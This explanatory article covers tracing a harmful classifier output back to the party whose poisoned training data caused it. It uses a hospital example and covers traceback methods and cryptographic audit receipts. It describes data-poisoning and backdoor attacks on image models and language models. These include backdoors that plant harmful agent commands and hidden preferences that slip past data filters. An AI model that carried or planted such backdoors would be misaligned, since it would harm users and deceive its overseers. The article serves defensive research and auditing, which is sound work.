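# Tracing a harmful model output back to the party whose training data caused it

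## The problem: many contributors and one wrong output

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a medical scan. A program trains the model by adjusting it until it reproduces the labels on a large set of examples. Few organisations have enough examples of their own, so several may contribute to one training set. Any contributor can then plant examples that make the finished model fail on chosen inputs while it works normally on everything else. Traceback is the procedure for identifying the training data, or the contributor, responsible for one such failure.

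In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) describe their work as the first attempt at traceback for deep neural networks. They took the idea from digital forensics, which reconstructs an attack from the traces it left. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) worked on the harder case in which the contributors' data must stay secret even from the investigator. Both teams intend traceback to complement defences that try to keep bad data out.

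### Ten hospitals and one scan

Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier for lung scans. Each hospital's radiologists label 5,000 scans "malignant" or "benign", and the hospitals combine them into a training set of 50,000. The model passes its tests and goes into service. Months later, a clinic runs it on the scan of a patient with a malignant tumour. The model returns "benign", and the patient goes home untreated. Shan and colleagues call an input together with its wrong label a *misclassification event*. The investigation starts from this one event, before anyone knows whether there are others.

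The hospitals are the *data owners*. Each holds its own scans and labels and can see as much of the other nine hospitals' data as their agreement allows. One firm may run the training with all 50,000 scans on its machines, or several firms may run it on servers that each hold an unreadable piece of the scans. The *operator* runs the finished model and opens the investigation after a complaint. The clinics are *service users*. They send scans and receive labels, but do not see the training data or the inside of the model.

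The *auditor* carries out the traceback. For Shan and colleagues, the auditor is the operator or a third party that the operator trusts, and has free access to the model, the training procedure and every training example. For Rose and colleagues, the auditor has only the event and a *training record*, which is whatever the training servers saved for a later audit. It computes on the record but cannot read the hospitals' data. The operator receives a *responsibility score* for each hospital and a list of the hospitals whose scores exceed a threshold. Rose and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the data owners, a minority of the operators and a minority of the servers. They also assume that the clinic is honest, since a dishonest one could report an event designed to incriminate a hospital.

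### Training, and where the scans go

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training a *loss function* measures how far the model's answer on an example is from the correct label. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the step in essence as

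θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss on a small random batch of examples, ∇ℓ for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this until the model is good enough.

Each training example therefore pulls the parameters in its own direction. An auditor can find the same kind of direction for the misclassification by computing the gradient for the clinic's scan with the label "benign". This gradient shows which change to the parameters would make the model more confident in that wrong answer. If some of one hospital's scans pulled strongly in that direction, they may have contributed to the error. The directions shift as the parameters change, so the comparison needs the parameters from when the model trained on those scans. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Rose and colleagues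 used 50 checkpoints in their main experiments on images.

What else the auditor can examine depends on how the hospitals organised the training. The simplest way is to send all the scans to one place, but privacy law often restricts this.

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) is a way for several computers to calculate a result from data that none of them can read. In a common form, each hospital splits every number in its data into random pieces that add up to the original, and gives one piece to each server. A single piece reveals nothing about the original number. The servers calculate with the pieces, exchanging messages, and finish with pieces of a trained model. As long as the dishonest servers are too few to break the protocol, they learn nothing about the scans beyond what the result reveals. This secrecy also makes a poisoner harder to catch, because nobody can look through the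 scans for odd ones.

In *federated learning*, the scans never leave the hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes, called a model update, to a central server, which combines the ten updates. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns of an additional attack, *model poisoning*, in which a participant sends a malicious update directly. A hospital that did this might have no poisoned scans for an auditor to find.

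### Data poisoning and four named attacks

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Some attackers want to make the model fail on everything, but such a model will also fail its tests. Traceback matters more for attacks that do not reduce the model's general accuracy. Four of these recur in the tracing experiments.

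A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. In the hospital example, the trigger might be a small mark in the corner of a scan. The attacker in *BadNets* is a firm that a customer has hired to train the model, so it can interfere with the whole training process. Rose and colleagues consider the same attack carried out by data owners, who control only their own examples and labels.

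BadNets needs planted examples with false labels, and a radiologist who looked at them would see the mistake. In a *clean-label* attack, the planted examples keep their correct labels. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who wants an airport's luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase. A person checks every training image, finds nothing wrong and labels each correctly, but the scanner still fails on that suitcase. This is an *instance-targeted* attack, which aims at one input chosen in advance and doesn't require anyone to alter that input. Geiping and colleagues made it work on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, by slightly changing 0.1% of the training images. The changes align the gradient of the planted images with the gradient the target would have under the wrong label, so training on them has the effect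 of training on a mislabelled copy of the target, even though they don't resemble it.

Jagielski and colleagues introduced an attack that targets a *subpopulation*, a group of inputs that resemble one another, such as scans of elderly patients from one type of machine. With 126 planted examples, they raised the error rate to 74% on one such group in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to normal. In the medical example, the attacker doesn't need to know which patients will come in or alter their scans.

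*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) combined a trigger with clean labels in an attack on image classifiers. (A later study of language models has almost the same name.) The trigger appears nowhere in the training data, so a search of the training images for a suspicious mark would find nothing. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were altered, the trigger produced the intended wrong label about 85% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

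The table's last column gives the share of the CIFAR-10 training set that was poisoned when Rose and colleagues tested traceback against each attack.

| Attack | Labels on planted examples | What the model gets wrong | Change to the input at deployment | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | Inputs with the trigger | Trigger added | 5% |
| Subpopulation | False | A group of similar inputs | None | 2% |
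| Witches' Brew | Correct | One chosen input | None | 1% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | Inputs with the trigger | Trigger added | 1% |

Where the auditor should look depends on the kind of attack. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at deployment. If the clinic's scan carries a trigger, whoever put it there had access to the scan and an interest in the planted data. Witches' Brew does not require the attacker to alter the scan, but the attacker must have had the target image, or something very close to it, before training began. A subpopulation attack leaves the auditor without either lead, since the patient may simply have belonged to the targeted group.

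The poisoned scans are a small share of each hospital's contribution. One per cent of 50,000 scans is 500, a tenth of what a single hospital supplied. If four hospitals split the 500 equally, each needs only 125 poisoned scans among its 5,000. Rose and colleagues ran most of their experiments with ten data owners, one to four of whom held poisoned data, so the hospital example matches their set-up fairly closely.

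### Cause, source and blame

Asking who is responsible for a wrong output combines three questions that need different evidence: which training examples caused it, which party supplied them, and whether that party is to blame.

A single training example is rarely the cause of a harmful output. Shan and colleagues stress that a poisoning attack needs a critical mass of planted examples, and that the contribution of any one is slight and hard to measure. In the Sleeper Agent results, the trigger worked about 25% of the time with 50 altered images, about 72% with 250, and about 85% with 500. An auditor therefore has to look for a set of scans, and removing one of them would probably change nothing. It is also possible that no planted scan was involved. The model may be inaccurate on scans of this kind, or somebody may have altered the clinic's scan to fool a sound model (an evasion attack).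 Investigators have to rule out both possibilities before they accuse anyone.

Shan and colleagues' method identifies the training examples responsible for a wrong output, and the operator then needs records of where each example came from. Those records may be more complicated than a list of ten hospitals, because training data can pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. Rose and colleagues trace the output directly to the hospitals and hide any scores for individual scans, because those scores could help someone work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set.

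Correctly identifying the source of the data may not settle who is to blame. Suppose the traceback leads to 500 scans under the name of the seventh hospital. The hospital may have planted them or bought them in good faith from a contractor, or an intruder may have added them on the training firm's server after the hospital delivered clean data. Shan and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that an operator could use a result to drop an unreliable supplier or secure a breached server. In the experiments of Rose and colleagues, a data owner counts as malicious if the attacker controls its data, whether or not the owner knew. Their success rates measure how well a method finds the source, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how often the hospital it finds would deserve punishment.

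### Counting right and wrong accusations

Suppose four of the ten hospitals supplied poisoned scans, and the auditor accuses three hospitals, two malicious and one honest. *Precision* is the share of accusations that are correct, here two out of three. *Recall*, also called the *true positive rate*, is the share of malicious hospitals that the auditor catches, here two out of four. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest hospitals that the auditor accuses, here one out of six.

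A method can have poor precision even if its false positive rate sounds low, because honest hospitals usually outnumber malicious ones. If one of ten hospitals is malicious, and a method always catches it but has a false positive rate of 10%, the nine honest hospitals would receive 0.9 false accusations per investigation on average. Over many investigations, almost half of the accused would be innocent. Rose and colleagues aim for a rate of 0.1%, which would produce about one false accusation in 111 investigations.

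Shan and colleagues measure precision and recall over training examples, not contributors. If an auditor flags 490 of 500 planted scans, along with 10 innocent ones, both measures are 98%. But if ten hospitals supplied scans and all the planted ones came from one hospital, the 10 innocent scans could be spread over the other nine. An operator who accused every hospital with a flagged scan would then accuse all ten.

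When the event was an ordinary mistake by the model, no hospital was malicious, so any accusation is false. Recall is then meaningless, but the false positive rate still applies. To set their threshold, Rose and colleagues train models on clean data, collect the mistakes those models make, and choose a score that only 0.1% of those mistakes would exceed, leading to an accusation.

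## The case for auditing after deployment as well as preventing attacks

Shan and colleagues doubt that any operator can keep every planted example out of the training set, and any that get through may cause harm that has to be traced. Researchers routinely break new defences for neural networks soon after their release. The same has happened in other branches of computer security, where operators now combine prevention with investigation after an attack.

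Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, made a similar case before anyone had built a traceback tool for neural networks. The argument starts from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's remark that no real-world system is perfectly secure, so people weigh the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from an attack. From this follows an old design principle called compromise recording, which holds that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace an elaborate mechanism for preventing it. Papernot expected the principle to be hard to apply to machine learning because researchers poorly understand how training shapes a model's behaviour on new inputs.

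Digital forensics shows what such a record is for. An investigator starts from an incident, such as a server that has stopped responding, collects the logs, links the events by cause and effect, and follows the links back to the origin. Network engineers do something similar after a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic. The traffic may carry false return addresses, so they use tracing tools to find its real source.

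Conventional forensics doesn't fully carry over to neural networks, because every training example adjusts the same parameters and is therefore a possible cause of the wrong output. Forensic investigators call this problem dependency explosion. Shan and colleagues consider it unworkable to trace the usual chain of causes through millions of examples, so an auditor has to estimate the examples' influence instead.

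### What prevention offers

The simplest defence is a filter that removes suspicious examples before training. It works well against planted data that looks odd, but an attacker can get round it without disguising the data. Shan and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks into the server after the filter has run and before training begins.

Other defences are meant to limit the harm from bad data that gets in. Robust training changes the training procedure to reduce the effect of planted examples, for instance by adding random noise or altering the training images. Some methods repair the finished model by removing the parts of the network that ordinary inputs barely activate. Rose and colleagues call such defences heuristic because they rely on assumptions about what clean data or an attack looks like. An attacker who knows these assumptions can try to design an attack that violates them.

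A *certified defence* comes with a proof that changing up to a certain number of training examples cannot alter the result. Most certified defences train many models on different parts of the data and let the models vote. Suppose the training firm divides the 50,000 lung scans among 100 models, 500 to each, and for one patient 80 models vote "malignant" and 20 vote "benign". Each scan is used to train only one model, so changing one scan can change at most one vote. An attacker would have to change 30 votes to force a tie, so changing 29 scans or fewer could not have altered the result. The proof does not cover larger changes, and the attacker in the hospital example has 500 planted scans. Models trained on only 500 scans each will probably also be less accurate than one trained on all of them.

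An operator could instead train one model per hospital and take a majority vote of their predictions. A malicious hospital would then have one vote in ten, however many scans it planted. But with four malicious hospitals, the wrong label would get a majority if two of the other six models also chose it.

Voting of this kind is also possible under MPC. MPC rules out ordinary filters, but researchers have built systems to replace them. Holmes lets data owners prove before training starts that their data passes certain statistical tests, without showing the data. Cerebro lets an auditor check the data afterwards, but only one data owner's dataset at a time. Rose and colleagues accept that checks like these stop some attacks but argue that they cannot stop all of them. A statistical test on 5,000 scans may well miss 125 that an attacker has altered only slightly.

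### Flaws that appear only in use

Even an operator who can read everything will have difficulty finding a backdoor before deployment, because it is still dormant and both its trigger and the wrong label it produces are unknown. After a failure, the auditor has the input and the wrong label, which make the search much easier. However, they lead only to the attack that caused that failure, and a different flaw planted by another data owner would stay dormant.

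*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for audits in general. An *a priori* audit takes place before deployment and runs a fixed set of checks on the data, the model or the training process. It can establish, for example, that a credit model meets a chosen standard of fairness. But someone has to think of each check in advance, so these audits mostly find problems that people already know about. A *post-hoc* audit begins when something has gone wrong.

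Lycklama and colleagues also argue that some audits need the prediction itself. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why, the auditor needs both the application and the model's output. Traceback is one of these audits, because the auditor compares the training scans with a gradient computed from the patient's own scan and its wrong label. A bad prediction may also go unnoticed when the model makes it. A missed tumour, for example, may be discovered months later.

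### Poisoning results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on poisoning concerns large language models. In *pretraining*, a developer trains the model to predict text in a very large collection of documents, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets to turn it into an assistant. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

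Until 2025, studies of poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

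The planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the *perplexity* of the model's output, meaning how improbable the text is, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 indicated visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

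This result makes it harder to rely on filters. If 100 documents are too few and 250 are enough, a filter has to bring the number down to about 100 to be sure of stopping the attack. The attacker chooses how many documents to plant, and so can raise the share the filter must catch, from 80% of 500 documents to 99% of 10,000.

Souly and colleagues caution that gibberish is a simple behaviour and that they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German.

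In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted documents, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, linked a trigger to a harmful command. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in a normal request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

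A small number of documents was much less effective here. Hu and colleagues also planted 2,500 documents containing roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish study's 250 documents. In a single training run with a rare string as the trigger, the finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. So the backdoor can survive clean post-training, but the figure of 250 probably doesn't apply to complicated behaviour.

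It doesn't carry over to every kind of poisoning either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference, such as fondness for the United Kingdom, in post-training data. The attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In most of their experiments the whole dataset was poisoned, which is far more than a typical data owner could manage. But none of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, even when they told the filtering model exactly how it worked or had another model reword every answer. Tests on the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when the preference needed a trigger. An auditor who traced a failure to examples like these might read them and find nothing incriminating.

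*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of more ordinary filters on a more realistic mixture, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 innocent ones, all of them mathematics problems with answers. Most of the filters found no poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

Anthropic's account of the 250-document study calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the planted data before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the training set, not writing enough of them. Papernot made a similar point in 2018, judging backdoors easier to remove than to insert robustly. But inspecting after the attacker has committed helps only if the defender eventually looks in the right place, and a misclassification is often the first indication of where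 to look.

### Whether tracing would deter attackers

Shan and colleagues expect traceback to explain attacks and also to strongly deter them, because attackers would risk being caught. An attacker who fails to get past a filter can try again, but a single successful trace is enough to hold the attacker accountable.

A simple model of deterrence is that a rational attacker refrains when

p × F > G

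where p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from the attack. If the gain is worth €100,000 and p is 25%, the penalty has to exceed €400,000.

The chance p that a planted failure leads to a penalty is lower than the accuracy of the tracing method, because tracing is only one of several steps. Suppose users notice and report half of all planted failures, the auditor names the right data owner in 90% of those cases, and half of those findings lead to a penalty. Then p is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22.5%. Raising the auditor's accuracy to 100% would raise p only to 25%.

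Repeated attacks make capture more likely, but they don't lower the penalty needed to deter the attacker. With a 25% chance of being caught each time, someone who makes five independent attacks has a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of being caught at least once, but also collects the gain five times. Someone who continues until caught will make four attacks on average, earn €400,000 and pay the penalty once, so the penalty still has to exceed €400,000.

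The chances of catching each attack are also probably not independent, because an attacker who has found a method that tracing misses will use it again. In the extreme case, tracing always catches a quarter of attack methods and never catches the rest. The chance of catching an attacker who uses the same method five times is then 25%, the same as for a single attack, rather than the 76% that independence would give. An attacker who can test methods against a copy of the tracing tool will have an even lower chance of being caught.

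The defender gains an advantage over time, provided the operator keeps the training record. Researchers can improve the tools for finding planted data after training, when the attacker can no longer change it. An attacker who plants data today therefore has to evade every tracing method developed before the operator deletes the record.

None of the works discussed here measures deterrence. Shan and colleagues report how accurately their method finds planted data and how well it withstands attempts to evade it. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare how often contributors plant data when they know an audit is possible and when they don't. That would be difficult outside a laboratory, since nobody can count the attacks that go unnoticed.

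### Objections

Traceback comes too late for the patient with the tumour, who has already gone home. Its defenders accept this, but argue that the same backdoor could fail the next patient and that an operator who knows the source can cut it off. This argument is weaker when an attack targets one chosen input, because the attacker may have no further use for the flaw. Operators also still need prevention and checks during use. Hu and colleagues recommend inspecting an agent's commands before it runs them, which could stop the harm even if no one knows who planted the data.

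Investigators may also find the data without being able to identify who supplied it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through public discussion pages on the web, where outsiders can add text to somebody else's site. An investigation might end at an abandoned account. The developer could still exclude the page or others like it, but there would be no one to punish, and p would be close to zero. The hospitals differ because each has signed an agreement and the operator knows who they are. Even then, a small firm may be unable to pay a large penalty. The operator could require a deposit or insurance in advance, but this would keep out small contributors who have done nothing wrong.

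Honest data owners may hesitate to join as well. Joining exposes a hospital to some risk of a false accusation, and it may decide the shared model isn't worth that risk. Shan and colleagues ask for reliable records of where the data came from and for a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. These safeguards would reduce the risk without removing it. But a hospital that uses the shared model also has reasons to want the other nine held to account.

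The records can also take up a lot of storage. For a model with ten million parameters, stored in four bytes each, fifty checkpoints need only 2 gigabytes, but a full gradient for each of the 50,000 scans at each checkpoint would need about 100 terabytes. Rose and colleagues avoid most of this by saving only the gradients for the model's final layer and compressing them.

Privacy is harder to settle with engineering. By an established security principle, a system should keep only the access it needs, and Papernot suggests that a machine-learning system might lose access to its training data once training ends. The law may also require a hospital to delete patients' scans. Deletion would rule out the method of Shan and colleagues but not that of Rose and colleagues, who split the training record among the operators so that none can read it alone. The hospitals would still have to accept that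 information derived from their patients' scans stays in storage for as long as an investigation is possible.

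## Opening an investigation: the event, the records and proof that they are genuine

When a complaint arrives, the operator should first save exactly what the service user sent and what the model returned. For the missed tumour, that means the scan file as it reached the model, the label "benign", the time of the request and the version of the model. Shan and colleagues assume that the auditor has the exact input. A cropped or compressed copy may look the same to a doctor but lack the small change that fooled the model. The operator also needs evidence that the label was wrong, such as a laboratory report on the tumour, because otherwise there may be no error to investigate.

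The next step is to reproduce the error by running the saved scan through the same version of the model. Prediction involves no randomness, so the model should return the same label. If it returns "malignant" instead, the fault probably lies outside the model, perhaps in software that attached the label to the wrong patient. The version matters because operators retrain their models. If last year's version labels the scan correctly and this year's doesn't, the operator can look first at the data added between the two versions. Operators who hold the model only as secret pieces have to run the prediction jointly under MPC. Rose and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using a protocol that withstands dishonest servers, and one prediction took 2.25 seconds on a local network and 6.8 minutes over a simulated long-distance connection.

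The operator then secures the training record, or the full training data if the auditor will use Shan and colleagues' method. For each checkpoint, Rose and colleagues' record holds the parameters, the learning rate, a compressed gradient for every training example and the random matrix that compressed it. The training servers have to save all this during training, before anyone knows of an attack. Rose and colleagues warn that evenly spaced checkpoints may work badly if the model learns the planted behaviour very early or very late. Once an investigation opens, the operator should suspend any scheduled deletion and keep a copy where the people who ran the training can't alter it.

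An investigation can take days because, unlike a filter that inspects incoming requests, it doesn't delay predictions, though the operator may want to withdraw the model in the meantime.

### Poisoning or some other cause

Before looking for a culprit among the data owners, the operator has to find out whether poisoning caused the error. The error could also be an ordinary mistake by the model or the result of an evasion attack, in which somebody alters the scan to fool an unpoisoned model.

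Shan and colleagues suggest that the first round of their traceback method can also test for this. The method sorts the training examples into two clusters by their effect on the model's parameters. It then *unlearns* each cluster in turn, using a low-compute update to the model that approximately removes that cluster's influence. After each update, the auditor checks whether the model still makes the same mistake.

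If an attacker planted the error, the planted examples should fall mostly into one cluster. Unlearning the other cluster then leaves the mistake in place, so the auditor can rule that cluster out and continue with the rest. An ordinary error or an evasion attack depends on the exact position of the boundary the model learned between labels. Unlearning any large part of the training data moves that boundary, so the mistaken output should change whichever cluster the auditor removes. If the output changes in both cases, the auditor concludes that poisoning was not the cause and stops.

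Shan and colleagues tested this on four evasion attacks and five datasets, with 100 altered inputs for each combination. The attacker can see the model's parameters in two of the attacks and can only send inputs and observe the outputs in the other two. They added 100 ordinary errors per dataset, for 2,500 events in all, and the method didn't mistake any of them for poisoning. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.12%, the method would still make no mistakes in 2,500 events about 5% of the time. Shan and colleagues also ran the evasion attacks with default settings and didn't adapt them to fool the test. They acknowledge that an attacker might craft a "false flag" event that leads the method to an innocent data owner, although this would be harder than ordinary evasion and would require access to the training data.

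Some innocent errors may resemble poisoning more closely than the ones in this experiment. Suppose the radiologists at one hospital mistake a rare tumour for a benign growth and mislabel 200 scans. A model trained on those scans may repeat the mistake, and unlearning the other hospitals' data would probably not correct it. The test would then correctly attribute the error to particular scans, but it would indicate poisoning when nobody had attacked the model. A real attack could also escape the test if its planted examples were divided between the two clusters, because removing either cluster might then affect the error.

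Rose and colleagues set the threshold for an accusation using the ordinary mistakes of clean models, so an ordinary error should rarely score high enough to accuse anyone. They don't separately test what caused the error, so when no score exceeds the threshold, the operator doesn't know whether the model made an ordinary mistake or the method missed an attack. The threshold also offers no particular protection against evasion, since an input that someone has optimised to fool the model may not score like an ordinary mistake.

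Neither approach replaces simpler checks. The operator can look for an odd mark on the scan, take a second scan of the same patient, or test the model on similar scans from the same machine. If the model gets the second scan right, it is more likely that someone altered the first, either to include a trigger or as an evasion attack. If the model fails on many similar scans, the cause may be a subpopulation attack, or the model may just perform poorly on that group of patients.

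### Three ways to falsify the evidence

So far the auditor has assumed that the event, the model and the training data are genuine. Each comes from a party with something to lose or gain. A hospital that planted scans can remove them and give the auditor a clean dataset. An operator who wants to hide a badly trained model can submit a different one. A service user can report a prediction that the model never made.

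Lycklama and colleagues point out that even an auditor whom everyone trusts will calculate a false result from false data. To be sure that nothing has changed since, the auditor would have had to watch the training and every prediction. In principle, MPC could replace the auditor by running continuously from the start of training to the last audit. But MPC becomes much slower as more parties join, and the servers would have to protect and refresh a large store of secret pieces for years. In practice, the servers that train a model stop working together afterwards, and other servers may handle the predictions.

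The usual tool for linking separate occasions is a *commitment*. A hospital, for example, feeds its data and a random number into a public formula and publishes the short result. The formula has to be *binding*, meaning that the hospital can't later find different data that gives the same result, and *hiding*, meaning that nobody can work out the data from the result. The random number helps keep the data hidden, because without it someone who suspected what a record contained could feed that guess into the formula and check whether the results matched.

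### Receipts for training and for predictions

*Arc*, the auditing framework of Lycklama and colleagues, uses commitments and digital signatures to link a prediction to the model that made it and the data used to train that model. Its three phases (training, prediction and audit) can run on different servers.

Lycklama and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a fixed group of parties from the start and can change anything those parties store, submit or transmit. They also assume that at least one of the parties who provide inputs or receive results is honest, as is at least one server in every phase that uses MPC. Many of the faster MPC protocols need an honest majority. The assumption about data owners is much weaker than the one behind responsibility scores. Even if nine of the ten hospitals were dishonest, Arc could still guarantee that the audit used the original data, but the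 scores might be worthless because the method of Rose and colleagues expects only a minority of data owners to be malicious.

Before training, each hospital commits to its 5,000 scans and their labels and sends the commitment to the training servers. It also splits the scans into secret pieces for the servers, which together check that the pieces match the commitment. The servers then draw the random numbers needed for training, such as those that set the order of the scans. They commit to these numbers too, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise manipulate the model just by reordering genuine data.

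When training ends, the servers commit to the finished model and jointly sign a list containing the ten dataset commitments, the commitment to the random numbers and the commitment to the model. Each hospital checks that all the servers sent it the same list and that the list includes its own commitment, then signs it. The operator verifies the signatures and recomputes the model commitment from the model it received. The signed list, called the *training receipt*, is hard to forge if even one hospital is honest, because a false list would lack that hospital's signature.

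A clinic that wants a prediction identifies the model by its commitment. The operator supplies the model and the training receipt, and the prediction servers stop if the model doesn't match that commitment, so the operator can't quietly use a different one. The servers calculate the label, commit to the scan and the label, and sign the result together with the dataset and model commitments. The operator also signs. Before accepting the label, the clinic checks all the signatures and both new commitments. It then keeps this longer *inference receipt*, along with the scan, the label and the random numbers needed to prove later what the commitments contain.

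Because the service users keep the receipts, the operator doesn't have to maintain an archive that grows with every prediction, and in Arc only the service user who received a prediction can request an audit of it. If the clinic loses its receipt, the operator can't open the investigation alone.

### The audit and the party who disrupts it

The audit works backwards from the prediction to the training data. The table lists the steps before the analysis, using Lycklama and colleagues' numbering.

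| Step | What happens | Whom a failure implicates |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | The clinic submits the scan and label in secret pieces and sends the receipt to everyone | – |
| A.2 | The parties check the operator's identity and signature, and that the rules permit this type of audit | The clinic |
| A.3 | The clinic proves that the scan and label match the receipt | The clinic |
| A.4 | The operator submits the model and proves that it matches; the audit servers verify the record of the prediction | The operator |
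| A.5 | Each hospital submits its dataset again and proves that it matches; the audit servers verify the record of the training | The hospital whose data does not match |

If the clinic presents a receipt with an invalid operator signature at step A.2, the clinic is at fault, because an honest clinic would have refused the receipt when it received the prediction. At step A.5 of the written protocol, the servers name the operator if verification fails. That makes sense for a bad signature in the training receipt, since the operator accepted the receipt and passed it on. In the explanation and the security proof, however, a dataset that doesn't match is the fault of the party who submitted the data, and the table follows them.

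After these checks, the audit servers run the chosen analysis on the secret pieces (step A.6) and reveal the result to the clinic. The analysis might be a traceback that scores the hospitals, or a test of whether the prediction was fair or would stay the same if the scan changed slightly. An operator who wanted to use Arc for traceback would probably change the last step, because Rose and colleagues' design sends the accusations to the operators instead of the service user.

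A guilty hospital might try to stop the audit before it reaches a result. In many MPC protocols, one dishonest participant can do this by sending invalid messages, and the others won't learn who did it. Lycklama and colleagues accept that risk during training and prediction, but they require *identifiable abort* for audits because the culprit could otherwise halt every attempt without being found out. With identifiable abort, if anyone disrupts the calculation, the audit servers learn who at least one of the responsible parties is. This works only if all the participants receive the same messages. Otherwise a dishonest party could send a valid proof to one server and an invalid one to another, causing the two servers to accuse each other.

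Only the audit servers learn the disrupter's name. A stronger guarantee would let everyone else, including the hospitals, verify it, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the known protocols for this too inefficient. The servers first use a faster protocol that cannot identify a disrupter, and repeat the audit with the slower identifiable-abort protocol only if somebody stops the first attempt. The commitments ensure that the second attempt uses the same data as the first.

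Step A.5 is a problem for hospitals that have deleted their scans, perhaps because the law required it. They can't submit the data again, and an audit that followed the protocol would treat them like hospitals that refused to cooperate. The training record of Rose and colleagues doesn't require the original scans, and they suggest that operators could add commitments to their system. For example, the training servers could commit to the record itself when they save it. The audit could then check the saved gradients against that commitment, with no hospital present.

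### Comparing a whole dataset at one random point

Each of the proofs in steps A.3 to A.5 must show that secret pieces spread across several servers add up to the data in a short commitment. Lycklama and colleagues call this a *proof of consistency*. The obvious method is for the servers to recompute the commitment from the pieces and check that it matches the original. A standard hash function such as SHA3 makes the commitment very short, but it uses many operations that are slow under MPC, and the servers have to repeat them over the whole dataset.

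Cerebro, an earlier system for joint training under MPC, uses a different type of commitment, called a Pedersen commitment. Adding these commitments together gives a valid commitment to the sum of the underlying numbers. The servers can therefore check one random combination of all the numbers in a dataset instead of each number separately. However, every number needs its own commitment, so the commitments take up space in proportion to the data.

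Arc combines a short commitment with a fast check by treating the dataset as a polynomial. If the data consists of the numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_d, then the polynomial is

g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d z^d

and the hospital commits to g before training. To check the data later, the parties choose a random number β. The servers calculate g(β) from their secret pieces, which is cheap because each server only has to multiply its own pieces by known powers of β and add them up. The hospital then proves that the polynomial in its commitment has the same value at β.

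For example, a dataset of the numbers 3, 1 and 4 has the polynomial 3z + z² + 4z³, which equals 42 when z = β = 2. If the hospital changed the last number to 5, the result would be 50 and the check would fail. But the numbers 5, 0 and 4 also give 42 when β is 2. A hospital that knew β in advance could find such a substitute, so the parties draw β only after the hospital has committed and submitted its pieces.

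Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than d points. If β is equally likely to be any of p possible values, then altered data will pass with a probability of at most

d / p

The implementation takes p, a 76-digit number, from a standard elliptic curve. If a hospital has 5,000 scans of 50,000 pixels each, d is 250 million, and the chance that an altered dataset passes is below one in 10⁶⁷.

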